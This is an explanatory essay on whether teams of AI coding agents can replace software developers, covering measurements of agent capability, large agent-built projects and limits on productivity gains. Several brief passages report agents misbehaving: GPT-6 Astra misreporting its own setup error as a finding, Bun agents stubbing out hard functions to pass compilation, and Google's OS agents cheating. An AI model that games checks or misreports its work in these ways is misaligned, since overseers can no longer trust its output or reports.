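# Can teams of AI coding agents replace software developers? The productivity case and the maintainability objection

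## What is being claimed, and what does a software developer's job include?

Software developers turn a need into a working program and then keep that program useful. They write source code, the text that specifies what a computer should do. A codebase is all the source code of one program or project, and a repository stores the codebase together with its history. Until recently, people typed nearly all of this code themselves. At some companies AI systems now write much of it, which has started an argument over how many developers a software project still needs.

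AI coding tools have developed from assistants to agents to teams of agents. A coding assistant suggests how to finish a line of code as the developer types, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A coding agent takes over a whole task. It reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results and tries again, without needing a person between steps. An agent team is several coding agents working on one project at the same time, directed by a person or another agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that by early 2026 many developers had agents working on several tasks at once. This made it harder for METR to measure developers' speed by how long they took on each task.

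Those who expect large savings argue that one developer directing many agents could release as much software as a whole team does now. In their view, teams are large mainly because one person can write only so much code in a day. Agents remove that limit, they argue, but people who know what the agents should build remain scarce. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, made a strong claim about agents' ability in September 2026, after early access to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Its writers had run more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through the model on their own practical tasks, and they placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Their judgment is based on heavy use rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns what the model can do, not how many people a company needs.

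The objection is that output volume does not measure durable software. Counting lines of code or finished changes does not show whether anybody will be able to understand the code in five years, fix it when it fails, or add to it without breaking something else. A developer who produces ten times as much code also has ten times as much code to maintain. Both positions can draw support from the same month of work, because the output can be counted at the end of the month, but it takes longer to learn how much work the code will take to maintain.

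### One feature, from request to upkeep

Suppose a company sells accounting software, and a customer who invoices in dollars asks to send invoices in euros as well. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) uses an accounting system to show how many people handle a short request like this. A manager writes a brief, vague requirement. An accounting expert expands it into a detailed one, in the vocabulary of accounting. A systems analyst settles the basic architecture and translates the requirement into a specification, in the vocabulary of programming, and a programmer writes code from that. Other people validate, test, document and modify the result. In a small firm, one developer may have to do nearly all of this work.

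For the euro invoices, somebody first has to decide whether to use the exchange rate on the invoice date or the payment date, and where the accounts should show any gain or loss if the rate changes in between. These are questions about accounting and the customer, and a developer can't answer them by reading the code. The developer then has to choose a design. One option is to store every amount together with its currency, which means changing a good deal of existing code. Another is to leave the dollar amounts alone and add one column for euros, which takes an afternoon.

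After these steps, the developer writes the feature itself and adds tests for it to the test suite, a set of programs that run the software automatically and check that it behaves as expected. One new test might create an invoice for 100 euros at a known exchange rate and compare the dollar total with the right answer. The older tests run too, and if one fails, the new feature has broken something that used to work. A test suite catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

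The developer then submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. In code review, another person reads the changes and decides whether to accept them, reject them or ask for revisions. On many projects, a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, makes this decision. Accepting a pull request into the main codebase is called merging it. The company then releases a new version, and customers start to use it.

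Most of the feature's life comes after its release. Two months later, a customer complains that a refund does not match its invoice, because the software used the exchange rate from the day of the refund. Someone has to find the relevant code, work out why it was written that way, and fix it without breaking anything else. A year later, the sales department wants to add pounds and yen. If the developer chose the extra column, each new currency needs its own column and a change everywhere the program adds up money. Developers call this technical debt, the future work created by design shortcuts that save time now. Maintainability is broader: it is how easily and safely people can understand, correct and extend software after it is written. Tests at release may not reveal a difference in maintainability, because both designs could pass the same ones.

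This last point matters for how AI systems learn to program. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it needs a way to grade them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observe in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AI developers can easily grade whether an agent's pull request passes an existing, comprehensive test suite. It is far harder to grade whether the code is maintainable and avoids both technical debt and early decisions that constrain the project later. They are not sceptical of automation, since they write for Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is a fully automated economy, but they say the field has to solve this grading problem.

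### Lines of code, engineering work and jobs

People often confuse three claims: that AI writes most lines of code, that AI does most of the engineering work, and that companies need fewer developers. Each could be true while the next is false.

A claim about the share of lines that AI writes is a claim about authorship, and one can check it by counting. Compilers, which translate developers' code into instructions for a processor, already generate nearly all the machine code in the world, as Erdil and colleagues point out, and software engineers did not disappear. But a compiler translates a precise program so reliably that hardly anyone reads the result, whereas an agent fills in what a loose request left out, so somebody has to check its assumptions. Agents can also do things that no compiler ever did, such as tracing a fault from a customer's complaint. The history of compilers therefore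 shows that one cannot infer job losses from the share of lines, but not that the jobs are safe.

The share of engineering work that AI does is harder to establish, because that work includes every stage of the euro invoice feature. An agent could write all the code for the feature without making many of the design decisions, such as which exchange rate to use. Erdil and his co-authors expected in May 2025 that AI would soon write the vast majority of lines of code, and that engineers would shift their time to defining the scope of applications, planning features, testing and coordinating across teams. Agents can also do parts of those tasks, especially testing. Whether AI does "most" of the work therefore probably depends on whether work is measured by hours, difficulty or consequences for the business.

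The number of developers depends on how much software people want once it becomes cheaper to make. In 2000, a web developer had to write a lot of custom code for a feature such as an endlessly scrolling page. By 2025, a ready-made library did the same in a few lines, yet Erdil and colleagues note that employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years. The tools of that period still left the deciding and checking to people, unlike a system that took over every stage. Erdil and colleagues expect such a system eventually, but they think it would have to handle nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and so might arrive only after AI had taken over much other office work. Jobs could also be lost without such a system, since a company may cut its developers because it expects savings that never come.

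### An old promise

People have hoped to do without programmers for about as long as programming has existed. Rich and Waters recall that in the 1950s, "automatic programming" properly described assemblers and compilers, which spared people from writing machine code by hand. As each success became ordinary, people applied the phrase to whatever came next. The two researchers had built an experimental programming aid at MIT called the Programmer's Apprentice, and by 1992 they were hearing what they called the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming. In this version, an end user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, a machine with knowledge only of programming returns an efficient program, and nobody programs any more.

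Rich and Waters found six myths in this picture. One is that the machine needs no knowledge of the field it writes for. A short description works only between parties who both know the subject, because the listener has to fill in what the speaker leaves out. A system that served all end users in all fields without human help would therefore have to be an expert in everything, and they counted the belief in such a system as a separate myth. They also denied that requirements can be complete, using a cash machine as their example. It is easy to write that the customer enters a password and chooses an amount, but this leaves out what the machine compares the password with, who protects that record from fraud inside the bank, and what happens when the line to the central computer fails. Programming also involves more than a request and a result, because users begin with a vague idea, find out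 what they want by looking at early versions, and want something else the next day.

The remaining two myths are that programming will end and that large-scale programming will end. Rich and Waters replied to the first that whatever people gave the machine instead of code would itself have to be carefully written, corrected and maintained. Spreadsheets had already shown this. They let office workers stop relying on programmers, but complex spreadsheets needed much the same maintenance as programs. On scale, they expected people to use any gain in productivity to build more ambitious software, so large projects and the need to manage them would continue. They predicted that automatic programming would be like a vacuum cleaner, which makes a person far more productive but leaves plenty to do, rather than a self-cleaning oven, which needs only the press of a button.

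Part of Rich and Waters's argument rested on the limits of AI in 1992. They thought conversation in ordinary English was far beyond the machines they had, and they saw no sign of a system with expert knowledge of every field. Current models converse fluently and have a good deal of accounting knowledge, so the first two objections are now much weaker. The points about requirements and iteration do not depend on how capable the machine is. If the customer has not decided which exchange rate applies, even a perfect programmer can only ask or guess. Rich and Waters wanted the machine to make reasonable assumptions and explain them. An agent can do that, but someone must then read the explanation and know whether it is right.

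### What agents can do in late 2026

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way and not by how long the model runs, at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026) gives figures from the start of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In January Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that forecast already felt much too conservative.

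In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and they add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

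Cotra's numbers already showed how hard it is to measure these horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left little to tell them apart. Cotra also thought the latest estimates were noisier than those of 2025, because METR had few very long tasks and had more often guessed, rather than timed, how long people would need for them. The speed of improvement is much better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92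 hours.

Such tasks also may not resemble a developer's job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those lengths from scores on a separate, general index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from METR's tests. Even so, a gap that large is a reason not to equate "a week's task" with a week of a developer's work.

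METR's update suggests that the difference may lie in whether a task calls for judgment. Models did worse on the new tasks that do, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear. METR (2026) similarly judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. None of these judgment tasks is about accounting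 software, but if the pattern carries over, agents should be strongest at writing and repairing the euro feature against a good test suite, and weaker at choosing between the two designs.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. In an earlier round in October, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average and did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended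 work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

A score of 65% does not mean the institute saves 65% of the labour, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work had a person submitted it, and someone still has to find and fix each mistake. They expect to save labour one task at a time, as models reach the full standard on each. Epoch has already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

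## How does one developer direct a team of coding agents?

*The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026) describes two ways for a developer to direct coding agents. A "conductor" works with one agent in a live session, reading each change as it appears and correcting the agent's course, and so is busy for nearly as long as the agent is. An "orchestrator" gives separate tasks to several agents, leaves them alone for minutes or hours, and gets pull requests back. The orchestrator's effort goes into describing the tasks at the start and reviewing and testing the results at the end.

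For the euro invoices, a conductor would ask one agent to change how the program stores amounts, check the result, move on to the invoice screen, and then do the tests. An orchestrator would give the three pieces to three agents at once. This is faster only if the pieces fit together, so someone has to decide how they will fit before the agents start. Osmani, a software engineer and author, expects developers to switch between the two roles. When an agent gets stuck, the orchestrator may have to work with that agent as a conductor for a while.

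Yegge's *Revenge of the junior developer* appeared in about March 2025 on the website of Sourcegraph, which makes coding tools. Yegge, who was running two agents in parallel at the time, predicted that developers would run "clusters" of agents by the second half of 2025 and "fleets" of 100 or more by early 2026. Supervisor agents would manage groups of coding agents and call in the developer only when a group got badly stuck. Yegge estimated that one agent cost $10 to $12 an hour, so a developer with five would spend about $50 an hour, or roughly $100,000 a year.

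Yegge's forecast of what would be technically possible held up well, since at least one company was running hundreds of agents under supervisors by January 2026. Yegge also guessed that each new way of working would make developers about five times as productive as the last, but the number of agents running doesn't show whether that was right.

### The workflow, step by step

A developer directing many agents starts with a specification, a written statement of what the software must do and within what limits. Osmani argues in *The Factory Model* (2026) that a vague requirement does more damage with fifty agents than with one, because each agent goes wrong in a slightly different direction. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had this problem when it used agents to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, its engineer Wilson Lin recounts telling the agents to implement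 the published standards for web pages, after which they went deep into features that pages rarely use. The agents also neglected speed until Lin added it to the instructions and enforced time limits.

Agents can help write the specification. Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He spent about three hours discussing with Anthropic's model Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other agents, further agents criticised it, and Sumner read it over. An agent could draft a specification for the euro invoices in the same way, leaving a person to choose the exchange rate.

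Next, the work has to be divided into tasks that do not interfere with each other. Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and a shared file in which each could lock a task so that no other agent would take it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. With no agent in charge, they also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. A planner agent is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand parts of the goal to sub-planners. Worker agents each take one task, finish it and report back to the planner that set the task.

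Locks worked better for Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic who had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into machine instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how an agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the repository, and the version-control system refused a second claim. This worked as long as there were many separate failing tests. It failed when the agents had to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively a single task, so all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest, so that each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Agents can do much of the work of dividing tasks, but here a person had to find a way to divide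 one that had seemed indivisible.

Each agent also needs its own copy of the code, or it will disturb the others' unfinished work. Sumner's agents at first shared one copy. Within about two minutes, one agent set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a command to discard everything followed. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies with 16 agents on each and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. Carlini gave every agent a private copy in its own sealed-off environment. At this step the developer mostly supplies machines and sets limits, which is easy to get wrong. Sumner forgot to raise the disk's speed setting, and a single slow search could freeze the whole run for minutes.

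The agents then write code, run the test suite, read the failures and try again. Most of Carlini's own effort went into this testing loop, because an agent works to pass the tests, and if the tests are wrong it solves the wrong problem. Carlini kept the test output short so that it would not crowd out the task, and added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, since an agent left alone would spend hours running all of them. Osmani advises having the tests written before the code and checking that they fail at first, because tests written afterwards tend to confirm whatever the code already does. The developer still has to make sure that the expected answers are right, such as the dollar total for an invoice of 100 euros.

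A second agent can review the change before it goes further. In the Bun project, at least two reviewers checked the work of each agent that wrote code. They ran in separate sessions, saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to find reasons the code would fail. One of them caught a change that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Another agent then applied the corrections. Sumner read a good deal of the code, but mainly checked that the reviewers were catching real differences between the old program and the new one. The reviewers and the tests still missed 19 known regressions, in which something that had worked before no longer did.

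When the agents' changes are merged, some conflict because two agents have edited the same lines. Carlini's agents often met such conflicts and resolved them on their own. Cursor tried putting one agent in charge of checking and merging everything, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, and Lin removed it. Lin also stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Small errors then appeared and disappeared at a steady rate, and Lin thinks such a system needs a clean-up pass before any release. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that most commits had no conflicts because the planners kept the tasks apart (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). But version control detects only conflicts in the text. If one agent assumes the invoice-date rate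 and another the payment-date rate, their changes may merge without warning, and someone has to notice the inconsistency.

A person settles whatever the agents can't. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that doesn't let its engineers write code. The engineers set priorities, turn users' complaints into criteria that an agent can check, and judge the results. If an agent fails, they ask which tool, rule or document it lacked, and have an agent add it. Sumner also repaired the process rather than the code. The agents had been told to get everything to compile, and had begun replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped within hours. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz counted only 88 commits from Sumner's own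 computer among the project's roughly 6,500.

Individual developers now work this way too, on a smaller scale. Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, reports building a system in 78 hours with seven agents, six on separate parts such as the user accounts and one on coordination. The developer worked for 20 to 24 of those hours. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, describes starting with one hour a night on a single feature of a video game and, about a year later, having agents that run around the clock and merge about eight pull requests a day. Corwin still spends an hour a night on the project, but now spends it playing the game, because automated tests can't check whether a game is fun.

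### Four large demonstrations

Most of these details come from four projects, which are also the best-documented examples of what agent teams can build. The figures below come mainly from the people who ran those projects.

| Project | Account | People | Agents at once | Time | Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | Lin | 1 lead engineer | About 2,000 at peak | Main run of about a week | Over 1 million lines | Not published |
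| OpenAI's internal product | Lopopolo | 3, later 7 | Not published | 5 months | About 1 million lines | Not published |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Carlini | 1 | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun in Rust | Sumner | 1 | About 64 at peak | 11 days | Just over 1 million lines | About $165,000 |

Cursor announced its browser in January 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", a phrase Goldman (2026) quoted in the Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. In the demonstration Willison watched, the browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN usably but slowly. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building support for it. The agents had also used existing libraries for parts that Lin wanted written from scratch. Lin blamed the instructions,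 which had not forbidden this.

Software Improvement Group ran the public code through the analysis tool it sells. The firm's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counts more than 3 million lines and gives the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a codebase with four stars, the firm's target for new systems. The score shows that a program can display real web pages and still be very hard to change. It doesn't prove that agents cannot write better code when someone asks for it, since Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment.

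The firm repeats a cost estimate of several million dollars, but a passage quoted in the forum thread *I love the quote from Gregory Terzian, one of the servo maintainers* attributes the same figure to the chatbot Perplexity, so the estimate deserves little weight.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of what was achieved. Days after the interview, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic page renderer in three days and 20,000 lines. The two programs differ in some of what they do, but the smaller one did enough that Willison no longer thought the job needed an elaborate team of agents and millions of lines.

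Carlini's compiler, from February 2026, can build a working Linux system for three kinds of processor and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it cannot yet replace a real compiler. It uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed.

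Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He concluded that design and stewardship matter more when implementation becomes automatic. The limits Carlini ran into were also the limits of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

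OpenAI's team set out to build a product that people would use, which ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes as an agent for analysing data. Work began in August 2025, and after five months the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests and hundreds of OpenAI's staff had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. Progress was slow at first, because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. Later the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their standards down as rules that a program can check. Background agents now look for violations and submit small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know whether the design will stay coherent over years. Outsiders can't easily judge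 either, because they can't inspect the code as they could with Cursor's browser.

The Bun rewrite is the strongest of the four because Bun was already widely used, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner merged the new version in May 2026, once it passed every existing test on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. It fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and in one test of 2,000 repeated builds it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June. Sumner has fixed all 19 regressions, most of which came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model that did the work, so the account is hardly neutral, but others can run the program and its tests.

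The bill also probably works out close to the $10 to $12 per agent per hour that Yegge expected. If 64 agents had run nonstop for 11 days, $165,000 would be just under $10 per agent per hour. They did not always run at full strength, so the true rate was higher.

Critics of the rewrite object mainly to the kind of Rust it produced. One contributor to the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that an ordinary rewrite would have produced code in Rust's normal style, whereas this one added technical debt that will take more money to remove. Sumner agrees that the style isn't normal Rust, but it was deliberate. The new code follows the old almost line by line so that the existing team can still read it, and the team plans to rework it gradually. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual memory checks do not fully apply. Whether the code counts as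 technical debt depends on how much of it the team reworks.

Two later projects were larger in some respects, but less is known about them. In May 2026, Google had 93 agents build a small operating system that can run the game FreeDoom. They built it in 12 hours from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92 according to mcp.directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026). mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) adds that the agents cheated at one point.

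That autumn a small team used agents to start ArtCraft, a set of free copies of commercial programs such as Adobe's. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports on a study of the project by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch. Within six weeks the first seven programs averaged about half a million lines each, but they also averaged about 300 contributors each, so ArtCraft is not an example of one developer doing the work of many. Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of the commits and pull requests, though Sobania and Briesch do not say whether people or agents made them.

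### Why these projects were easier than ordinary work

Nearly all of these projects copied something that already existed. The C language has a published standard, large test suites, and an existing compiler, GCC, that the agents could use to get correct answers. Lin chose a browser partly because browsers are well specified. The agents could read the web's standards in the repository and compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* lists Cursor's other long runs, which included a Windows 7 emulator and an Excel clone.

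Bun's agents had the most to work from. The existing 535,496 lines of Zig fully specified what the new program should do. The tests made more than a million checks, and because they were in TypeScript rather than Zig, they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Willison calls this a crucial factor. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that another company would need a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Gergely thinks a company with the first two would more likely than not succeed, because models are good at routine migrations. The remaining question is how much to spend, though Gergely expects most such projects to cost less than Bun's.

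When a project has a reference program, most of the decisions have also been made already. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun by hand in a year, and people spent several more years working out what it should do in thousands of odd cases. The agents only had to reproduce those decisions. Their work was still valuable. Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have stopped nearly all other progress for a year. But the euro invoices have no older version to copy and no tests yet, so someone still has to decide how they should work.

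OpenAI's product was the only large demonstration without an existing program to copy, and its estimated gain was much smaller. Sumner thinks the Bun rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year, so finishing it in 11 days with one engineer took about a hundredth of the human time. Lopopolo estimated a tenfold gain for OpenAI's product. Both figures are guesses by people with a stake in the result, and OpenAI's team started with older models, so the lack of a program to copy can't explain the whole difference. It probably explains a good part of it, because Lopopolo's engineers had to keep deciding what to build and whether the result was acceptable.

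In June 2026, six engineers at the warehouse-technology company Element Logic used agents to rebuild the core of their warehouse platform in four days, according to Software Architecture Gathering's *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026). They knew the old platform and had a simulator to test against, and the new system ran against it from end to end. Even so, their architect left open whether the system was ready for production, how much design debt they had taken on, and whether anyone could keep up that pace for more than a week.

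## Why would this replace many developers, and how large could the gain be?

If agents let each developer finish more work, a company can build more software or employ fewer developers. The argument that many companies will employ fewer has four premises: agents can do most engineering tasks, each task needs little human attention, the rest of the job does not limit output, and demand for software does not grow as fast as output per developer. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark claim that even if models stopped improving, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee would direct a pyramid of agents.

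Whether a gain in output eliminates jobs depends on how much more software companies want. If output per developer quadruples, a company that wants twice as much software needs half its developers, and one that wants four times as much needs all of them. We can learn how demand responds in practice only from employment figures, but we can use simple arithmetic to learn a good deal about how large the gain in output could be.

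### Writing most code and replacing engineers

Erdil and colleagues expect full automation eventually, and in a May 2025 essay they explained why it had not happened yet. They observed that models already beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks, but that anyone who used an agent such as Claude Code soon learned to watch it closely. They blamed the training data rather than the learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning makes a model good at the tasks it is trained on, and in 2025 those tasks poorly represented the job. The essay compared this training to learning software engineering without internet access or the chance to work with more than two people at once. Erdil and colleagues proposed training models on records of professionals at work, and then in much richer and more varied environments. They expected models eventually to learn from their own successes and failures on the job,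 as people do.

Erdil and colleagues count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with engineering expertise. They think many engineers could move into product management or engineering management before then. Because AI takes over coding much earlier than the rest of the job, they conclude that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and also one of the last.

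Their forecast that AI would soon write most code has come true for some developers. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. On average, they said that agents had written about 47% of their work code in the previous month without their help. About 22% put the share above 80%. These figures are rough, since respondents chose from broad bands and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112%. Favaro and Clark report a higher share at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

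Engineers do more than write code, but this protects the profession better than it protects individual jobs. A company can cut staff long before agents can do everything. It can go from five developers to one or two if the work that agents leave takes few enough hours for one or two people to finish in a working week.

### The attention limit

Suppose a task takes a developer t hours by hand. When an agent does it, the developer still spends h hours describing the task, answering questions, and reviewing and correcting the result. Delegating therefore lets the developer finish at most t/h times as many tasks in the same time. If a task takes eight hours by hand and delegating it takes one hour of the developer's time, the limit is eight times as many. If delegating it takes three hours of the developer's time, the limit is about 2.7 times.

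This limit does not depend on the number of agents, so adding more helps only while the developer has attention to spare. If an agent works alone for four hours and then waits while the developer spends an hour on its task, five agents keep the developer fully busy, and a sixth only makes the queue longer. One developer could keep the fleet of 100 agents that Yegge imagined busy only if each agent worked alone for 99 hours for every hour of the developer's attention. Supervisor agents can help only if they answer questions and catch mistakes that would otherwise reach the developer.

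Failed tasks also take up developers' attention, and even a modest failure rate can remove most of a large gain. Favaro and Clark report that Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up by 50 percentage points in six months. Suppose a developer delegates eight-hour tasks, spends one hour of attention on each, and has to redo the other 24% by hand. The average task then takes 1 + 0.24 × 8, or about 2.9 hours of the developer's time, and the limit on the productivity gain falls from eight times to about 2.7 times. This calculation is pessimistic because many of the unsuccessful sessions probably needed a correction rather than a fresh start. Anthropic had another copy of Claude judge the sessions, and it counted one as a success only if it clearly met the user's request without corrections.

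METR (2026) came close to measuring t/h in a February study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. It estimated h by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. It estimated t by having a model read a summary of each session and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

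METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates made by people, and were usually too high. Staff who estimated their own gains also gave lower numbers. The method may also understate h, since a developer who reads code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the count. Even a true ratio of 4 would not make a person four times as productive. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four in meetings. That day contains 16 hours' worth of coding and four of meetings, so the overall gain is 2.5 times.

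Epoch AI used a similar method on the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026 included at least 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier, and about a quarter included at least 12 hours. Contributors may have done other work on those days, but an eightfold gain was not typical in this repository, even though its contributors were building a coding agent. Epoch AI considers its figures an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

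Better models can reduce h. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to speed up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot, and its task had a result that a computer could time, so it shows less about tasks where a developer must decide what the software should do.

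Much of the remaining attention goes into such decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. For the euro invoices, a developer who understands exchange rates can settle the question in a sentence, while one who doesn't may need an afternoon. The value of h could therefore differ greatly between the two developers, even with the same agents.

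### The parts of the job that do not speed up

Developers can't delegate everything they do, which limits how much faster their work can get overall. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes this limit for a program when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, and the gain is 1 divided by that amount.

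If a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week (30%) coding, the other 28 hours would remain even if coding became infinitely fast, so the developer would be at most 40/28, or 1.43, times as productive. Coding eight times faster would make the developer 1.36 times as productive. That is already most of the possible gain, so a much better coding agent would add little.

Survey estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding vary widely. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* puts the share at 32%, including time spent improving existing code, while Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* puts it at 16%. Both companies sell tools to developers. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that they spent about 11% of their time coding, 12% on communication and meetings, 9%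 debugging, 6% designing systems and 5% reviewing code. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. If coding took no time, the coding shares of 32%, 16% and 11% would limit developers to 1.47, 1.19 and 1.12 times their current output, respectively.

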